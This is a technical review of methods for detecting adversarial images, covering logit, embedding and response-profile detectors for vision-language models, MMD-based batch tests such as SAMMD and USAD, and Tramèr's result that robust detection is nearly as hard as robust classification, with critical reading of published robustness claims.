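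### Logits under added noise

A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting the scores to probabilities. In 2019, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a statistical test based on how the logits change when random noise is added to an image. The noise partly undoes an adversarial perturbation, so the true class's logit tends to rise. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) replaced the test with a trained classifier, then presented an attack that evaded both detectors.

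Their classifier took 20 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image: the ten logits and their averages over 256 noisy copies. It was a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 800 images were enough to train it. With a little noise, it caught 99.9% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 96.6% for the statistical test. With a tenth of the noise, the test caught only 38.2% but the classifier still caught 97.8%, so it was using information in the logits beyond the drift toward the true class.

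Roth and colleagues had suggested that an attacker would look for a wrong label that survives noise. The classifier still caught 93.5% of such attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Hosseini and colleagues then had the attack copy clean images instead. They averaged the logits of clean images in the target class, with and without noise, and pushed the adversarial image's logits toward those averages. They also retrained the detector on these mimicry examples, and finally on 25 rounds of new examples made against its latest version. At a 5% false positive rate, the shares of attacks caught were:

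| Detector's training examples | Ordinary attack | Mimicry attack | Attack on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 100% | 1.6% | not run |
| Mimicry attack | not run | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of attacks on the detector | not run | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The figures in the last column are below 5%, so attacked images were flagged less often than clean ones. The attacks fooled the image classifier more than 99% of the time and stayed within an L∞ budget of 8/255.

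Hosseini and colleagues concluded that statistics of the logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The small number of features makes this plausible, though a failure after 25 rounds with one small network doesn't prove it. The attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to match only 20 numbers, and no classifier can distinguish two images with identical input features. A detector with fewer features takes less compute to train but leaves the attacker fewer values to match.

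### Comparing detectors on the same attacks

Published scores are hard to compare because each group chose its own networks, attacks and measures. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors in the same experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. Some of their attackers knew everything about the protected model, some knew its training data but not its architecture, and some could only observe its outputs. They pointed out that Carlini and Wagner had shown how to break ten detectors but had not compared their performance. They also released their test code and a benchmark website so that others could add new detectors.

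Testing detectors on the same benchmark makes their scores comparable, but their ranking still depends on which attacks it includes. On CIFAR-10, changing one setting of the C&W attack lowered the LID detector's ROC-AUC from 0.99 to 0.83, enough to move it from the top of many tables to the bottom.

### GeoDetect

Work on the design in 2026 has moved to vision-language models. A model such as CLIP converts images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained to place matching images and captions close together. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores an image by comparing its embedding with those of clean images. Its scores are LID, density, the Mahalanobis distance, and the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours (k-NN). Only LID needs a trained classifier, because it produces one feature per layer. The others need just a threshold.

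They support the method with a theorem that an embedding far enough from the clean sheet has a larger average distance to random clean embeddings than a clean one has. Distance from the sheet alone does not guarantee this. If clean points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, the centre is as far from the circle as any point inside it can be. Yet its average distance to the clean points is 1, compared with 1.27 for a point on the circle. The k-NN distance handles this case correctly, since the centre's nearest neighbours are a full unit away. The scores used in practice may therefore be better than the theoretical argument for them.

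Against fixed attacks on CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, all four scores had an ROC-AUC of at least 0.96 on five image-classification datasets. They did worse on ALBEF, which merges image and text in another encoder, when the attack targeted the merged embedding. Under that attack, their ROC-AUC on ImageNet was between 0.52 and 0.81.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also attacked the detector. They subtracted the k-NN or LID score, with a fixed weight of 0.1, from the quantity the attack maximises. The attack used one batch of clean images for comparison and the detector used another, so the attacker did not know the exact neighbours. For matching photographs to captions in the Flickr30k collection, the ROC-AUC values before and after were:

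| Model and target of the attack | k-NN, fixed | k-NN, detector-aware | LID, fixed | LID, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), image embedding | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (transformer), image embedding | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF, merged embedding | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| TCL, image embedding | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
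| TCL, merged embedding | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust in this setting, which is hard to reconcile with k-NN scores no better than guessing for ALBEF and TCL. The LID detector scored as low as 0.32, which means it usually ranked attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. Scores were higher on the second dataset, COCO, at 0.68 to 0.74 for k-NN and 0.84 to 0.95 for LID.

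In the two rows where the LID score rose, an attack with more knowledge did worse than one with less, which resembles one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The detector compared each image with fewer neighbours in the second test, which may explain part of the rise. A poor search probably explains the rest. LID has a misleading gradient because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the attack alters the image, and nobody tuned the weight of 0.1 to each model. The higher LID figures are therefore best treated as upper limits on the detector's performance against a good attack.

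### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) also uses the text side of the model. The detector compares an image with 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and reduces the similarity scores to 43 features. Most of the features are averages, spreads and maxima within a category. Others measure whether related phrases get similar scores, the Mahalanobis distance between the scores and the clean average, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network uses these features to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

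The ROC-AUC values below are for CIFAR-10 with one of three image encoders. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, and Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

| Training attack | C&W | MI-FGSM | Flow | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as test attack | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| PGD | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.978 |

Across all three datasets and encoders, the detectors trained on PGD scored between 0.90 and 0.998 on the other attacks. These are good results for attacks outside the training data, but ROC-AUC makes the loss look smaller than it is. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate is

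Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645).

The formula fits this detector well. In one experiment the ROC-AUC was 0.987, for which the formula gives a detection rate of 93%, the same as the measured rate. With only the category features, the ROC-AUC was 0.947, and the predicted and measured rates were both 74%. On C&W attacks, the ROC-AUC dropped from 0.996 to 0.904, which by the same formula lowers the detection rate from 98% to 58%.

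The researchers then made detector-aware versions of the PGD, C&W and Flow attacks against this detector and four older kinds. The response profiles averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. The k-NN, Mahalanobis and density scores averaged about 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 to 0.75 on STL-10, and LID averaged about 0.65 on both. The newer features are clearly better under a common protocol, but an ROC-AUC of 0.79 corresponds to catching only about 31% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

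Against fixed attacks, a baseline that uses only the model's highest class probability was sometimes better. On Tiny ImageNet, it had a higher ROC-AUC than the 43 features in 6 of 15 combinations of attack and encoder. On STL-10, however, the response profiles did much better in every combination. The baseline takes about 6 milliseconds per image, while the full detector takes about 29 because it runs the encoder on four versions of each image.

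### Moving a detector to a new network

In GraphRectify (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who also developed the response profiles, measured how much performance a hidden-layer detector loses when the network it monitors changes. Their detector summarises each of four stages of a network as a list of 128 numbers, and a small graph network checks for unusual relationships among the lists. They trained the detector on fixed PGD examples, then moved it to a different network and ran four detector-aware attacks.

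Reusing the detector without adaptation gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.30, well below chance. On SVHN it was 0.16, because the old detector still separated clean and adversarial inputs but usually ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing every score would have given 0.84, slightly better than the 0.82 from training a new detector there, but a defender would need labelled examples from the new network to know that the scores should be reversed.

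With GraphRectify's adapter, the old detector averaged 0.877 over three datasets and three pairs of networks, compared with 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch. Training from scratch was better with 1% of the training data, at 0.789 against 0.764, but the old detector with the adapter had the higher average from 5% upward. The adapter needs the old network's features for each image, so the defender has to keep running the old network alongside the new one.

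By the formula above, 0.877 corresponds to catching about half of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and even that may be optimistic. A single-step attack brought GraphRectify down to 0.836, but a 100-step attack with the same budget only brought it down to 0.912, although more steps should make evasion easier. The attack maximises the classifier's loss and minimises the detector's loss with equal weight, and the classifier's loss can keep growing long after the label has changed. The extra steps may therefore have increased the classifier's confidence in the wrong label while making the attack easier to detect. An attack that targeted the detector as soon as the label changed might do considerably better.

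### Property of the input or signature of the attack

A detector can do well on fixed attacks because adversarial inputs share some property, or because it recognises how particular programs alter images. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues found evidence for both in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning*. They standardised the values entering one hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, grouped them as unusually low, ordinary or unusually high, and derived 176 features from the groups' counts and sums. A neural network trained on 11 attacks correctly classified 96% of adversarial images and 93% of clean ones.

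They also used the network to identify the attack. They treated six of the 11 attacks, including C&W, DeepFool and Square Attack, as one group because these were too similar to tell apart. The network identified the right group 93.5% of the time. BIM, PGD and one form of Auto-PGD each had its own group, although all three increase the same loss in small steps within an L∞ limit. They differ in their starting points, step sizes and default settings, so a classifier that can separate them must be detecting some of these differences.

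One feature, the sum of the absolute standardised values, separated clean images from those altered by all 11 attacks at once, which looks more like a common property. But Manohar-Alers and colleagues did not include randomly noisy images, so the feature may only measure how much an image has been disturbed. They acknowledge that the detector still needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

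The choice of clean images can also create a misleading common property. Ma and colleagues discarded every image their model misclassified before attacking the rest. The model therefore classified all the clean images in their tests correctly, so a detector could score well by recognising signs of a mistake. Their CIFAR-10 model misclassified about 15% of clean test images. In ordinary use, the detector would also receive such images and might wrongly flag many of them as adversarial.

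AutoAttack, a common test of model robustness, can be an easy test for a detector. On STL-10, the baseline that uses only the highest class probability had an ROC-AUC of 0.88 to 0.91 against AutoAttack, 0.67 to 0.78 against PGD with the same budget, and 0.58 to 0.74 against C&W. On CIFAR-10, the gap between AutoAttack and PGD was much smaller, but the gap between AutoAttack and C&W was about as wide. AutoAttack searches for any input within the budget that the model misclassifies, without favoring inputs that are hard to detect. A detector can therefore score well against it for reasons that don't apply to an attack that fools the same model with less detectable inputs.

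## Two-sample tests with learned features, 2020 to 2026

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues detected batches of adversarial digits with an MMD test, but Carlini and Wagner found that the test missed examples from a stronger attack. In 2021, Gao and colleagues traced this failure to the test's design. Their version used a kernel built on the classifier's own features and detected adversarial photographs. Later groups adapted the idea to single inputs, to batches of only ten inputs, and to a defence that repairs suspicious batches instead of rejecting them.

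### Why a test can miss a real difference

When a two-sample test does not reject, it has found too little evidence of a difference, but the distributions may still differ. A test with a power of 10% misses a real difference nine times out of ten. Gao and colleagues call the 2017 results a paradox, partly because they take a p-value above the threshold to mean that both samples come from the same distribution. On the usual reading, the results are not paradoxical and only raise the question of why the test had so little power.

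They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack and Square Attack, and the Gaussian-kernel test again failed to detect the adversarial images. They blame three things:

- **A weak kernel.** A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all regions of image space alike and doesn't concentrate on those where the two distributions differ.
- **An untuned test.** Nobody had chosen the kernel's width to suit the task.
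- **Dependent data.** The permutation test assumes independent draws, but an attacker may send many altered copies of one picture.

Only the weak kernel and the lack of tuning can explain the missed attacks. Dependence causes the opposite error, false alarms.

### A kernel on the classifier's features

The new test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), measures the similarity of two images x and y by

k(x, y) = [(1 − β)·s(x, y) + β]·q(x, y).

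Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the activations just before the classifier's output layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and β is between 0 and 1. The factor q ensures that the full kernel is characteristic even if different images produce the same activations.

The kernel has only three parameters, β and the two widths. Gao and colleagues choose them to maximise MMD²/σ, where σ measures the noise in the estimate, because the test's power in large samples rises with that ratio. Maximising MMD alone could favour a kernel whose estimate is large but unreliable. They tune on 500 clean and 500 incoming images, then run the test on different images. The defender therefore needs no examples of the attack in advance, but has to collect hundreds of attack images before deciding.

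With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 500 images per set, SAMMD had higher power on all six attacks than the other tests compared, which included a classifier two-sample test and an MMD test with a kernel learned from pixels. On clean images, its false alarm rate was 5.3% for SVHN and 4.9% for Tiny ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack.

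The researchers also tried MMD on two kinds of feature that per-input detectors use, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance. Both tests had false alarm rates far above 5% on clean images, so the researchers dropped them from the comparison. They think these features react to any disturbance.

### Dependent inputs and the wild bootstrap

A batch with repeated images carries less information than a batch of the same size without repeats. Suppose a defender compares the mean of a feature in 500 independent clean images with its mean in a batch of 125 clean images, each sent four times. The batch mean is as noisy as a mean of 125 images, but a permutation test shuffles the copies as if they were independent. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would therefore have a rate of about 21%.

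Gao and colleagues studied two cases of dependence. In one, the attacker alters images that the classifier trained on, and in the other, the attacker makes four versions of each test image. They measured dependence with HSIC, a kernel statistic, computed between random sets of 500 images. It was up to 14% higher for adversarial images than for clean ones. This is weak evidence of dependence, because pairing images at random removes most of the dependence between them, and the increase may only reflect greater variety among strongly altered images. The four versions of each test image are clearly dependent even without a measurement, because they come from the same picture.

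Their remedy is the wild bootstrap, a method from time-series statistics. It doesn't shuffle the images. It multiplies the terms of the MMD sum by random weights that average zero, and repeats this many times to see how large the sum becomes by chance. Each weight depends partly on the one before:

W_t = e^(−1/l)·W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/l))·z_t,

where z_t is fresh random noise and l controls how long the dependence lasts. Neighbouring images get similar weights, so dependence between them carries over into the simulated noise.

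An MMD test with a tuned Gaussian kernel had a false alarm rate above 5% in both cases without this correction, and a normal rate with it. They chose the setting l = 0.2 because it brought the false alarm rate closest to 5% on clean images, which were independent. But this setting gives neighbouring weights a correlation of only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so it is unclear how much dependence the test can tolerate.

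### An attacker who knows about SAMMD

Gao and colleagues argue that retuning the kernel on incoming data gives an attacker no fixed test to target. They therefore attacked a version with fixed parameters, then ran the tuned test, SAMMD, on the resulting images. Images made only to lower the test statistic fooled the classifier 89% of the time. Images made to lower the statistic and raise the classifier's loss fooled it 61% of the time, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack. SAMMD still detected both kinds, and they conclude that evading the test weakens the attack.

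The figures also suggest that the search was badly balanced. Images made partly to fool the classifier fooled it less often than images made without regard to it, when they should have fooled it more often. The experiment shows that one simple attack failed, but a better search might have fooled the classifier more often while keeping the images closer to the clean distribution.

### From batches to single inputs

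Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, had already applied MMD and energy distance to the classifier's outputs instead of pixels. They compared samples as small as one input with clean images of the class the model assigned. On CIFAR-10, the ROC-AUC for single inputs ranged from 0.72 for FGSM with MMD to 0.94 for C&W with energy distance, and for 20 inputs at a time from 0.87 to 0.96. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

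Comparing a single input with a clean set turns MMD into something familiar. For one input y, n clean inputs xᵢ and a Gaussian kernel,

MMD² = constant − (2/n)·Σ k(xᵢ, y).

When MMD compares a single input y with a set of clean inputs, the similarities among the clean inputs are the same for every y, and y's similarity to itself is always 1. An input's rank therefore depends only on its average similarity to the clean inputs, as in the density score of Feinman and colleagues. The detector is then a density model that scores each input separately, so it loses the benefit of averaging over many test inputs, and its performance depends on the features.

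Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, took their features from a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from images. In doing so it estimates, at each noise level, the gradient of the log density, which points from an image toward more typical ones. Adversarial images tend to have longer gradients than clean images at the same noise level, but the ranges overlap heavily across levels, so a detector that uses one level is very sensitive to which one it uses. The expected perturbation score averages the gradient over many levels t:

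S(x) = average over t of ∇ log p_t(x),

where p_t is the distribution of clean images after noise of level t. The detector adds noise to the test image and to a set of clean ones, computes S for each, and uses the MMD between the test image's value and the clean values as its detection score. It keeps the direction of S as well as its length.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the values for adversarial inputs shift away from the clean ones if clean data are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction and the perturbation is one fixed vector. Under these assumptions, the gradient is a linear function of the input, so it can't separate the two groups better than the pixels do. Any advantage must come from how real images depart from a normal distribution. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector outperformed earlier ones against 12 attacks, but Zhou and colleagues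 describe it as vulnerable to attackers who also use diffusion models.

### Repairing suspicious batches

Rejecting a whole batch throws away any clean inputs in it. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) instead sends a batch that fails the MMD test through a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the attack's changes, and then classifies the result. Batches that pass go straight to the classifier.

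They start from a bound on the classifier's error rate:

error on adversarial inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + 2·TV.

The bound also holds without the factor of 2. They argue from the bound that an attacker who makes adversarial inputs look more like clean ones must also fool the classifier less often, which would explain why such detectors resist attackers who know about them. But the bound uses TV, while the detector measures MMD. MMD can be small even when TV is close to 1, so an attacker can lower the detector's score and still fool the classifier just as often.

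DDAD tunes its kernel once, on a single attack, and then keeps it fixed. It trains the denoiser to reduce the MMD between clean and denoised images while keeping the classifier's labels correct. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, DDAD classified 94.2% of clean images and 67.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 87.5% and 63.4% for the best comparable model trained on adversarial examples. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it classified 53.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

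The attack behind these figures was meant to account for the whole defence, but its printed algorithm changes the images to raise both the MMD and the classifier's loss. Raising the MMD makes a batch easier to detect, and detected batches go to the denoiser. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the 67.5% mostly measures how well the denoiser works, and they did not include an attack designed to evade the test and reach the classifier without denoising.

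In mixed batches, accuracy on the whole batch fell from over 90% to about 80% as the adversarial share rose from zero to about 30%, because the test often classified the batch as clean, which left its adversarial inputs unrepaired. For systems that receive one input at a time, the researchers suggest queuing inputs until there are enough for a batch, perhaps 50. Queuing makes the test usable but adds a delay, and an attacker who sends one adversarial input among 49 ordinary ones will probably still evade the test.

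### Measuring spread and sensitivity to noise

MMD tests still lost power on small batches. In a demonstration by Zhou and colleagues, the power of an MMD test on the classifier's features fell from 91% with 100 adversarial inputs to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. In June 2026, they proposed Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), which replaces MMD with two other statistics. They argue that MMD compares averages, while attacks often change how widely the features spread and how strongly they react to noise.

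Variance discrepancy (VD) compares spread. For a distribution P and a kernel k on the classifier's features,

V_P = E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′) and VD = (V_P − V_Q)².

V is small when inputs resemble one another and large when they don't. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two clean inputs, 0.40 between two adversarial inputs and 0.48 between a clean input and an adversarial one. The squared MMD is then 0.60 + 0.40 − 2·0.48 = 0.04. V is 0.40 for the clean inputs (1 − 0.60) and 0.60 for the adversarial ones (1 − 0.40), a gap of 0.20. VD squares this gap, so it increases whether an attack makes the features more concentrated or more scattered.

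With a Gaussian kernel, the gap between V_P and V_Q is at most twice the MMD, so any difference that VD can detect also makes the MMD positive. VD's advantage is greater power in small samples, because it reduces each batch to a single number that can be estimated from a few inputs.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how sensitive a classifier's features are to noise in the input. An adversarial input often lies close to a decision boundary, where a little noise can change the features a lot. PCD adds random noise to each input 200 times, records the features each time, and computes their covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and in which directions. It then compares the matrices from the incoming batch with those from clean inputs, using a squared MMD with a kernel for matrices.

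Zhou and colleagues used artificial two-dimensional data to check that VD and PCD respond to different changes in the data. When they widened the spread of the incoming points, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the points toward the decision boundary, PCD rose from zero to 1.6 and VD hardly changed. USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to the information they share, and sets its threshold with a permutation test.

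### Small batches and mixed batches

Against PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, USAD detected every batch of 10 adversarial images. SAMMD detected 29% of them, and the best of three tests that combine several MMD kernels detected 75%. Of USAD's two statistics, VD alone detected every batch and PCD alone detected 49%. With a budget of 1/255, USAD's power was about 0.8 even with 50 images, and adding MMD as a third statistic lowered its power from 0.77 to 0.61.

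In practice some of a batch is likely to be clean. With batches of 50 and the 4/255 budget, the share of batches that each test flagged was:

| Adversarial share of batch | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| None | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

VD holds up well because mixing two groups adds to the spread. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, with distribution A, the batch has

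V = (1 − η)·V_P + η·V_A + η(1 − η)·MMD²(P, A).

The last term comes from the distance between the groups, and it can also hide an attack. If V is 0.50 for clean inputs and 0.47 for adversarial ones, the squared MMD is 0.04, and a quarter of the batch is adversarial, the formula gives exactly 0.50. This equals the clean value, so VD is zero. USAD did worse than VD alone when the adversarial share of the batch was low, because PCD added little but noise.

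Larger batches increase USAD's power, but not when very few of the inputs are adversarial. With a budget of 8/255 and an adversarial share of 10%, power rose from 0.65 with 50 inputs to 0.96 with 1,000. With a share of 5% it rose only from 0.15 to 0.40, and with 1% it stayed at about the false alarm rate. The clean reference set had only 100 images throughout, which limits the precision of the comparison at any batch size, so a larger reference set would probably improve these figures.

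### Attacks that target USAD

Zhou and colleagues also modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic in use. The test power, again with a budget of 4/255, was:

| Statistic | 10 inputs, fixed | 10 inputs, detector-aware | 50 inputs, fixed | 50 inputs, detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PCD | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| USAD | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

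VD, the best statistic against the fixed attack, lost the most power. The fixed attack changed the spread of the features only as a side effect, and an attacker with a reason to suppress that change could largely do so. A larger batch restores some power because any remaining difference becomes detectable with enough samples. This option isn't available to a detector that tests one input at a time.

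USAD did much worse in a second test, flagging only 44.8% of batches of 50 made with a detector-aware version of C&W. (The same kind of attack reduced a recent per-input detector's detection rate to 0%.) The size of the changes may explain much of the difference from USAD's PGD result. The C&W changes had a mean L2 size of 0.072, while PGD could use up to 0.87 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In another experiment, VD detected only 45% of batches of 50 made with ordinary C&W, so small changes may be hard to detect even when the attacker ignores the test. The description of USAD as robust fits its PGD result much better than its C&W result.

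### Harmless changes also trigger the test

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the data can trigger their method, because it tests whether two distributions are equal. They tried it on CIFAR-10.1, the unattacked counterpart of CIFAR-10. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, PCD flagged 7.8% of the batches of 50 images and VD flagged 9.8%. Both detected every PGD batch.

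These rates are low partly because the batches were small. Liu and colleagues' learned-kernel test had detected a difference in most runs with about 1,000 images from each collection. CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild shift, since its makers tried to reproduce the original. A new camera or a change of season could alter the features far more.

The proposed solution is to test whether the distributions are *close enough*. The defender raises the threshold until harmless batches seldom exceed it. With a threshold that flagged 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD detected 99.6% of PGD batches and VD detected 99.9%. This works if the defender has examples of the harmless changes to expect and attacks cause larger changes. A higher threshold lets an attacker who knows about the detector change the distribution more without being flagged. The experiment did not test this, because it used only fixed PGD.

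### What a batch alarm means for a per-input classifier

A batch test shows whether the stream of inputs has changed, which is enough for some purposes. Gao and colleagues imagine a company that buys labelled data from several annotators and wants to know which ones supplied tampered images. A batch test would suit this company because the data already arrive in batches, there is time to collect hundreds of images, and the company can discard a whole delivery.

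The test can't show whether a change is hostile or which inputs caused it. VD and PCD are sums of contributions from individual inputs, so an operator can rank the inputs in a flagged batch by contribution, but Zhou and colleagues note that the guarantees cover only the batch as a whole.

High power on batches doesn't imply accuracy on single inputs, whether the clean and adversarial features differ in mean or in spread. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 for clean inputs and 0.5 for adversarial ones. The lower spread is easy to detect in a batch of 50, but typical adversarial values are also common among clean inputs. The best single-input detector is right 66% of the time, and if it may flag only 5% of clean inputs, it catches 10% of adversarial ones.

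The two-sample tests since 2021 only slightly strengthen the case for per-input classifiers. They show that the 2017 failure came from the test used then, and that adversarial inputs leave a measurable difference in the classifier's features. Trained detectors had already shown this difference, with accuracy figures that apply to single inputs. The work on dependence is useful to anyone who trains such a detector, because altered copies of one picture in both the training and test sets will inflate its measured accuracy.

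The batch test has more practical benefit when used for deciding when to run the per-input detector, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. If a detector catches 90% of adversarial inputs and flags 5% of clean ones, only about 15% of its alarms are correct when 1 input in 100 is adversarial. If attacks come in bursts, and the batches that the test flags are 20% adversarial, about 82% of the detector's alarms in those batches are correct. An attacker can evade the batch test by spacing adversarial inputs far enough apart that no batch looks unusual.

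## Robust detection compared with robust classification, 2020 to 2026

An attacker can evade a batch test by including only a few adversarial inputs in each batch, so a per-input detector has to be robust without such a test. Ideally, it would withstand every change within a budget ε. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, if computing time is unlimited, building such a detector is about as hard as building a classifier that no change of size ε/2 can fool. Researchers have tested robust classifiers for longer and more consistently than detectors, so the proof can be used to check detection papers' claims. Most of the claims that Tramèr checked look implausible. Detectors trained against informed attackers have more believable results, but they do no better than robust classifiers at the budget used in training.

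### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Treat the model and its detector as one system, which either gives an input a label or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean input x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it y.
- It either rejects or labels as y every input within distance ε of x.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Robust accuracy is the share of clean inputs on which the system is robust. A classifier can't reject, so it is robust on x only if it labels every input within its budget as y.

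Tramèr turns any such system into a classifier. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on z. If the system accepts z, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x into z, moving it by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because x lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. If the search finds a different accepted input w first, then w is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. Since the system is robust at that distance and accepts w, it must label w as y. The same reasoning applies to step 1, because z is also within ε of x.

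The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every clean input where the system was robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate on clean inputs, because it copies the system's label whenever the system accepts.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits or correct one. Clean inputs correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's change to noise on the line.

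The converse turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for ε. The detector rejects an input z if the classifier gives any input within ε/2 of z a different label from z. Suppose the classifier is robust on x, whose correct label is y. It labels every input within ε/2 of x as y, so the detector accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, to z, the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint y. If the detector accepts z, the classifier must give z the same label as the midpoint, which is y.

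Tramèr states both results for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, but the converse also requires the halfway point to exist. It exists for the L2 and L∞ norms, but not for the L0 norm when the attacker may change an odd number of pixels, because L0 counts only whole pixels.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and every clean input is either 0 (class A) or 10 (class B). A system labels inputs below 1 as A and inputs of 9 or more as B, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker who starts from 0 can reach at most 8, which the system rejects.

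The derived classifier should then withstand changes of up to 4. If the attacker moves 0 to 4, the system rejects 4, and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs in that range are below 1, so it returns A. If the attacker moves 0 to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9. The only accepted input there is 9, and the classifier wrongly returns B.

The converse starts from a classifier that labels inputs below 5 as A and the rest as B. This classifier is robust at distance 4. Rejecting every input within distance 4 of a differently labelled input reproduces exactly the system above.

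The converse can reduce clean accuracy. If some clean members of class A had the value 2, the classifier would label them correctly, but the detector would reject them for being too close to the boundary. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What the slow search means in practice

Tramèr's construction is not a usable way to build robust classifiers because the search in step 2 has too many images to check. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε/2 at 4/255, each of the 3,072 whole-number brightness values can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10^2931 images. Gradient descent is a practical substitute, but it may fail to find an accepted image even when one exists.

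A developer can test a detector's claimed robustness at ε by altering clean images by ε/2, running a gradient search for accepted images within another ε/2, and checking their labels. If the system is robust at ε, every accepted image the search finds has the right label. Any wrong label is a successful attack, since the image is still within ε of the clean original.

The construction also uses the trained system as it is, so it needs no more training data. Tramèr argues that this makes an implausibly good detector suspicious, even though the classifier derived from it is slow. His reason is that too little data seems to limit robust classifiers more than too little computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing power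 would help.

Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier for a task can exceed a certain robust accuracy at ε, no detector can exceed it at 2ε. (The paper's example has ε/2, but its theorem gives 2ε.) Computational limits don't carry over, because an efficient detector would imply only a slow classifier. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, but these results don't rule out an efficient detector for the same tasks.

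### Checking published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from the error rates:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate − clean error.

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses. The formula is pessimistic because it may count the same image twice, for instance when the model misclassifies a clean image and the detector also rejects it.

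For 12 of the 14 detectors, the result implied a classifier that, at half the detector's budget, was more robust than the best one he knew of. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector of Ma and colleagues implied a classifier with at least 99% robust accuracy on MNIST at an L2 budget of 2.1, where the best real classifier had 72%. None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

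A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reportedly missed at most 5% of detector-aware attacks on MNIST while flagging at most 20% of clean digits. The attacks could change an image by up to 8.9 in L2 distance, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore often replace a 4 with a real 9. No detector could catch that, so the reported attack must have been far from the strongest one possible.

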